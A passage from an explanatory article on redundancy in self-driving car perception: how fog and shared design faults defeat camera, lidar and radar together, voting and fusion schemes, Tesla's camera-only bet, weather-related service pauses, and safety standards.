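| Mud on a camera lens | Yes, radar and lidar still work |
| A fault in the camera network | Yes, if the other channel runs separate software |
| Fog | Partly, but only the radar keeps its full range |
| Glare that hides a red light | No, radar and lidar can't detect its colour |
| An object missing from the training data | Only if one channel learned from different data or detects obstacles by shape |
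| An outdated map | Only if the sensors reveal the change |
| A wrong prediction or driving rule | No, if both channels use the same one |

Fog is a difficult case for Mobileye's split because it affects sensors in both channels, and their mistakes differ only partly. The camera misses objects, while the lidar detects phantom ones when its pulses reflect off droplets, but in the Ingolstadt tests fog also hid distant surfaces from the lidar. A distant pedestrian may therefore be missing from both the camera and the lidar data, and the backup channel then depends on its radar.

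Both channels also rely on the same kind of driving rules. Mobileye checks each channel's view of the surroundings with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that calculates safe distances from the vehicles' speeds and assumptions about how hard they can brake. If the assumed braking is harder than a wet road allows, the calculated distance will be too short for both channels. Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup show that a wrong prediction can cause a crash even when the sensors detect the vehicle.

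Mobileye does not specify in these descriptions whether the two channels learn from the same list of objects. BMW goes further in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. Its example system has separate camera, lidar and radar channels, each trained on its own recordings. The engineers also check the software used for training and evaluation, because a fault there could affect every channel. Channels trained on separate recordings can still share errors. If annotators use one list of classes for all the recordings, a mattress may be missing from every channel's training. In the experiments on small images, separate training data did little to prevent shared errors.

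*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a backup that contains no AI. The main path uses several different neural networks, and a switch can hand over to the backup, which is conventional software, in scenes that the training data did not cover. The backup could stop for an overturned lorry without recognising it as a lorry. But the switch has to detect that the networks are wrong, which is hard when they all label the lorry as empty road with high confidence.

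### When the channels disagree

If one channel reports an obstacle and the other doesn't, the car needs a rule for what to do. It could brake whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. But Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued in a talk summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* that with three sensors, this triples needless braking. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree avoids most of the needless braking.

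These hypothetical figures show the drawback. In clear weather, each sensor misses 0.1% of obstacles and reports a nonexistent one in 0.1% of checks. In fog, the camera and the lidar each miss half of all obstacles, and the radar misses 5%. The sensors' errors are independent of each other within each kind of weather.

| Rule | Obstacles missed in clear weather | Obstacles missed in fog | Needless braking in clear weather |
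|---|---|---|---|
| Use the radar alone | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Brake if any sensor reports an obstacle | 0.0000001% | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| Brake if two of three agree | 0.0003% | 27.5% | 0.0003% |

The majority rule is excellent in clear weather, but in fog it is more than five times worse than the radar alone, because the camera and the lidar outvote the only sensor that still works well. A car could give the radar more weight in fog, but it would then depend on its degradation detection to recognise the fog.

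A majority vote also works only for yes-or-no decisions. If three systems propose three different paths around an obstacle, there may be no majority. Mobileye therefore uses a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system plans a path, and the guardian checks whether that path is safe. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the path from the fallback system. A dangerous path gets through only if at least two of the three systems fail. For braking, Mobileye's example uses the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the lidar as fallback. This arrangement is equivalent to a majority vote and has the same weakness in fog.

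*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a similar method that tests each channel's planned path against the other channels' pictures of the surroundings. If one channel places a pedestrian safely away from the road and another places them at its edge, a path that looks safe in the first picture may lead to a collision in the second, so the car can choose a different path. In the paper's tests, even a third channel with limited abilities clearly helped the car keep driving.

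Cross-checks, like monitors, have more trouble with lasting errors than with brief ones. In the tests in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), a monitor could detect a brief error of more than 2 metres per second in a vehicle's speed, because real vehicles cannot change speed so abruptly. It could reliably detect a constant error only above 6 metres per second (22 km/h).

### One combined picture

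Many developers accept some dependence between sensors because combining their data early can reveal objects that no single sensor detects with confidence. Suppose the camera, lidar and radar each receive a faint signal that is ten times as likely if a pedestrian is present as if the road is empty. If the car brakes only when the evidence reaches 100 to 1, no sensor triggers braking alone, and neither does a majority vote. But multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000 to 1, so the car brakes.

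That multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent. If a cloud of spray caused all three, the combined system would be far too confident that a pedestrian was there. Fusion is therefore still vulnerable to shared causes, although a network trained on enough examples of spray could learn to discount such signals.

Weast probably exaggerates how fragile a combined system has to be. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described a robotaxi that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in a wiper and blocked a camera lens, according to TechRadar. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, so the car probably had other views of much of the same area. But Dolgov's account is a single example that the company chose, and in the K-Radar experiments, a blocked camera made a combined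 detector worse until the researchers taught it to give unreliable images less weight.

Extra sensors of the same kind help when a branch or a splash of mud blocks one of them, but they help much less with fog or a design fault. The lidar maker Innoviz (2026) reports that each vehicle with Mobileye's self-driving system carries nine Innoviz sensors. A flaw in their common design could affect all nine.

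A design can also use both separate channels and one combined picture. In the BMW Personal Pilot L3, a "comfort channel" combines all the sensors and does the ordinary driving. Simpler checks based on the individual sensors run alongside it, and if at least two of them find a safety violation, the car switches to a fallback path. The car therefore gets the accuracy of fusion in everyday traffic without depending on it for safety.

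The framework's example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane shows how much BMW relies on keeping sensor failures separate. The system is allowed to fail in at most one in 2 million such encounters. With three independent channels and a majority vote, it meets that limit if each channel fails in no more than about one in 2,400. If the failures of every pair of channels have a correlation of 0.01, the limit for each channel drops to between one in 20,000 and one in 60,000, depending on how often all three fail together. The example excludes extreme weather because the car is supposed to detect it and hand over to the driver or stop.

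### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its new cars in 2021. *Tesla all in for computer vision* reports that Elon Musk asked that April, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He considered cameras much more precise and concluded that Tesla should improve them instead of combining them with radar. In August 2025, according to Futurism, he extended the argument to lidar, claiming that disagreements between sensors increase risk.

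Some evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. A sensor that often detects objects that aren't there can make a car brake needlessly, and in several of the weather experiments, adding a sensor lowered a detector's accuracy. But better fusion software usually removed the loss, which suggests that the problem was how the sensors were combined. Musk's own objection in 2021 was mainly to the quality of Tesla's radar. He told Electrek that he still expected much higher-resolution radar to improve the system.

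Critics reply that removing a sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the mistake. If the camera misses a stopped lorry but the radar detects it, the car has a reason to slow down that it would lack without radar. A system can also have rules set in advance for resolving disagreements, such as using the camera for colour and the radar for speed. The lack of a backup was already the main objection in 2021, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, and it is central to the crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating.

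The evidence from Tesla's cars is suggestive but weak. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report based on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, officials and other experts. They described more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar. Tesla's software and the number of cars using it were also changing, so these accounts can't show how much of the increase came from removing radar.

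Musk's remarks about Tesla's robotaxis are more direct evidence of a limit. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., still an hour before the midnight closing at its 2025 launch. Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Earlier in the year, he had claimed that Tesla's processing of raw camera data let the cars see at night and in strong glare.

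Lidar doesn't depend on light or contrast, which is why Lambert argues that it is the solution. It would help detect a kitten, but only at short range. In a lidar with beams 0.35 degrees apart, the rows of points are about 24 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a kitten 15 centimetres tall can fit between them. At 20 metres the gap is 12 centimetres, and at least one row should hit the kitten. A car travelling at 40 km/h can stop within 20 metres on a dry road. Detecting the kitten still requires software that can separate a few points from the road surface, and DonanımHaber notes that a Waymo car has also run over a cat.

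Tesla's strongest argument may be cost. Cameras are cheaper than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that serving the American ride-hailing market would take millions of vehicles. If cameras alone prove good enough, Tesla could build robotaxis for a fraction of Waymo's cost and expand faster. Supporters add that people drive using only their eyes. Dolgov agrees this proves that driving by vision alone is possible, but argues that with weak sensors, safety stops improving before it is good enough for a car without a driver. He leads a competitor, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as Musk does.

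Crash rates cannot yet settle the dispute. Tesla's robotaxis covered about 380,000 miles without a driver in roughly their first year, too few to measure how often rare crashes happen. The two companies' cars also differ in their software, maps and service areas, so even a reliable difference in crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors.

### Sensors that use different physics

A new sensor adds the most protection if the conditions that disable the others leave it unaffected.

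| Addition | Where it helps most | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging radar | Fog, glare and darkness | Traffic lights, wet mud on its cover |
| Thermal camera | People and animals in darkness or glare | Dense fog, debris as warm as the road |
| Sensor cleaning | Mud, slush and drops on the sensors | Fog, floodwater, unfamiliar objects |

*Imaging radar* measures direction more precisely than ordinary radar. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, resolving one degree requires an antenna about 23 centimetres wide. Engineers combine several transmitters and receivers instead of filling that width with receivers. For example, 12 transmitters and 16 receivers can act like 192 receivers. Arranging some vertically lets the radar measure height too, which helps it distinguish a bridge from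 a lorry underneath.

This makes imaging radar the most useful addition in fog, but its picture is much coarser than lidar's. On K-Radar, an imaging radar dataset, the radar-only detector was much less accurate than the lidar-only one in normal weather. Imaging radar may be good enough to stop the car for a large obstacle but too coarse for the car to continue its trip.

A thermal camera records the infrared light that warm objects emit, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. A grey kitten that blends into grey tarmac in an ordinary image can stand out in a thermal one. Headlights and low sun also interfere much less with a thermal camera than with an ordinary one. But an object may not stand out if it is as warm as the road, as a mattress may be after lying there for hours, or a person on a hot day. Droplets in dense fog are similar in size to these wavelengths, so they scatter the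 infrared light too. Windscreen glass blocks this light, so the camera has to sit outside, where it gets dirty.

Wipers, air jets, washer fluid and heaters can deal with dirt, one of the few causes that can impair cameras, lidar and radar at once. If wet mud covered a whole radar and weakened its signal by 10 to 13 dB each way, as in parts of Kang and colleagues' samples, the radar would lose about 70% to 80% of its range. Cleaning it would restore that range without adding a sensor. But the cleaning system can also become a shared cause of failure. If one tank supplies all the nozzles and the fluid runs out or freezes, every sensor stays dirty.

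### Keeping cars off the road

A company can keep its cars off the road during storms instead of designing them to drive through. In the hypothetical example with drizzle and downpours, downpours took up 1% of the time but accounted for 98% of the objects that both sensors missed. A company that parked its cars in every downpour would give up 1% of its service and avoid almost all of those joint misses.

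Forecasts are less exact. Suppose they predict 80% of the downpours, but half of the predicted hours have no downpour. The company then gives up 1.6% of its service and avoids 79% of the joint misses. More than 90% of the remaining joint misses happen in downpours that were not forecast, so a fleet that relies on forecasts still needs cars that can recognise a downpour themselves.

Waymo had been monitoring the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026 for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city centre received 59 millimetres of rain that day, nearly its average for the whole month. At least five robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets before Waymo paused the service. One passenger waited half an hour while remote staff tried to move her car to the right-hand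 lane. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but it does not make the remaining cars safer.

Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November. It cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety warnings, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An early pause prevents cars from blocking streets that emergency crews need, but it leaves passengers without rides, in this case at the start of Thanksgiving week. Waymo gave no date for resuming service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

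Waymo also uses narrower limits. After the floods in May, it told AccuWeather that it was restricting access to areas where flash floods could occur (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Its cars can drive in heavy rain, but the company may pause them when the rain is intense. It launched a service in Denver in September but is still testing its cars in snow there. Among other developers, Tesla restricts its Austin robotaxis by time of day, Zoox steers its cars away from active fires, and BMW's system asks the driver to take over in extreme weather.

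A limit works only if someone or something recognises that the car has reached it. Tesla's closing time is easy to check with a clock. Floods are much harder to recognise because cars generally have no instrument to measure a puddle's depth, as the Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou explained in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). In the same report, a passenger in Atlanta said her Waymo got out of one pool of water and drove into another a few minutes later, without slowing down as much as she expected.

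### What standards and regulators require

ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, requires developers to look for dependent failures whenever a safety argument relies on independence. They must consider causes such as a shared power supply, design fault or environment, and show that their countermeasures are sufficient. ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in a working system, allows lower validation targets for combined weaknesses only if they are independent. Neither standard sets a maximum value for the correlation ρ.

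BMW's framework describes a practical problem with applying ISO 26262 to redundant sensors. The standard grades safety requirements by how strictly developers have to meet them. Developers can apply a lower grade to redundant parts only if each part can meet the original requirement by itself. A camera or lidar channel that occasionally misses a pedestrian cannot, so every channel keeps the full grade. This rule prevents developers from using redundancy to excuse careless engineering, but it also means they cannot lower the grade by combining imperfect sensors. ISO/PAS 8800, newer guidance on AI in vehicles, does not solve this problem because it assumes that developers have already divided the vehicle's overall safety target into targets for its AI components.

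UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires strategies for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. It also states that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event. That wording covers a camera that fails alone, but it does not limit how often fog may impair the camera and the lidar together.

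The United States has no federal rule on which sensors a self-driving car must have or how independent they must be, and NHTSA is still working on broader competency standards. In 2026, American regulators mostly acted after something had gone wrong, as with the recalls of Waymo's and Zoox's cars. California's freeway ban applied to Waymo's whole fleet but did not prescribe how the company should fix its software.
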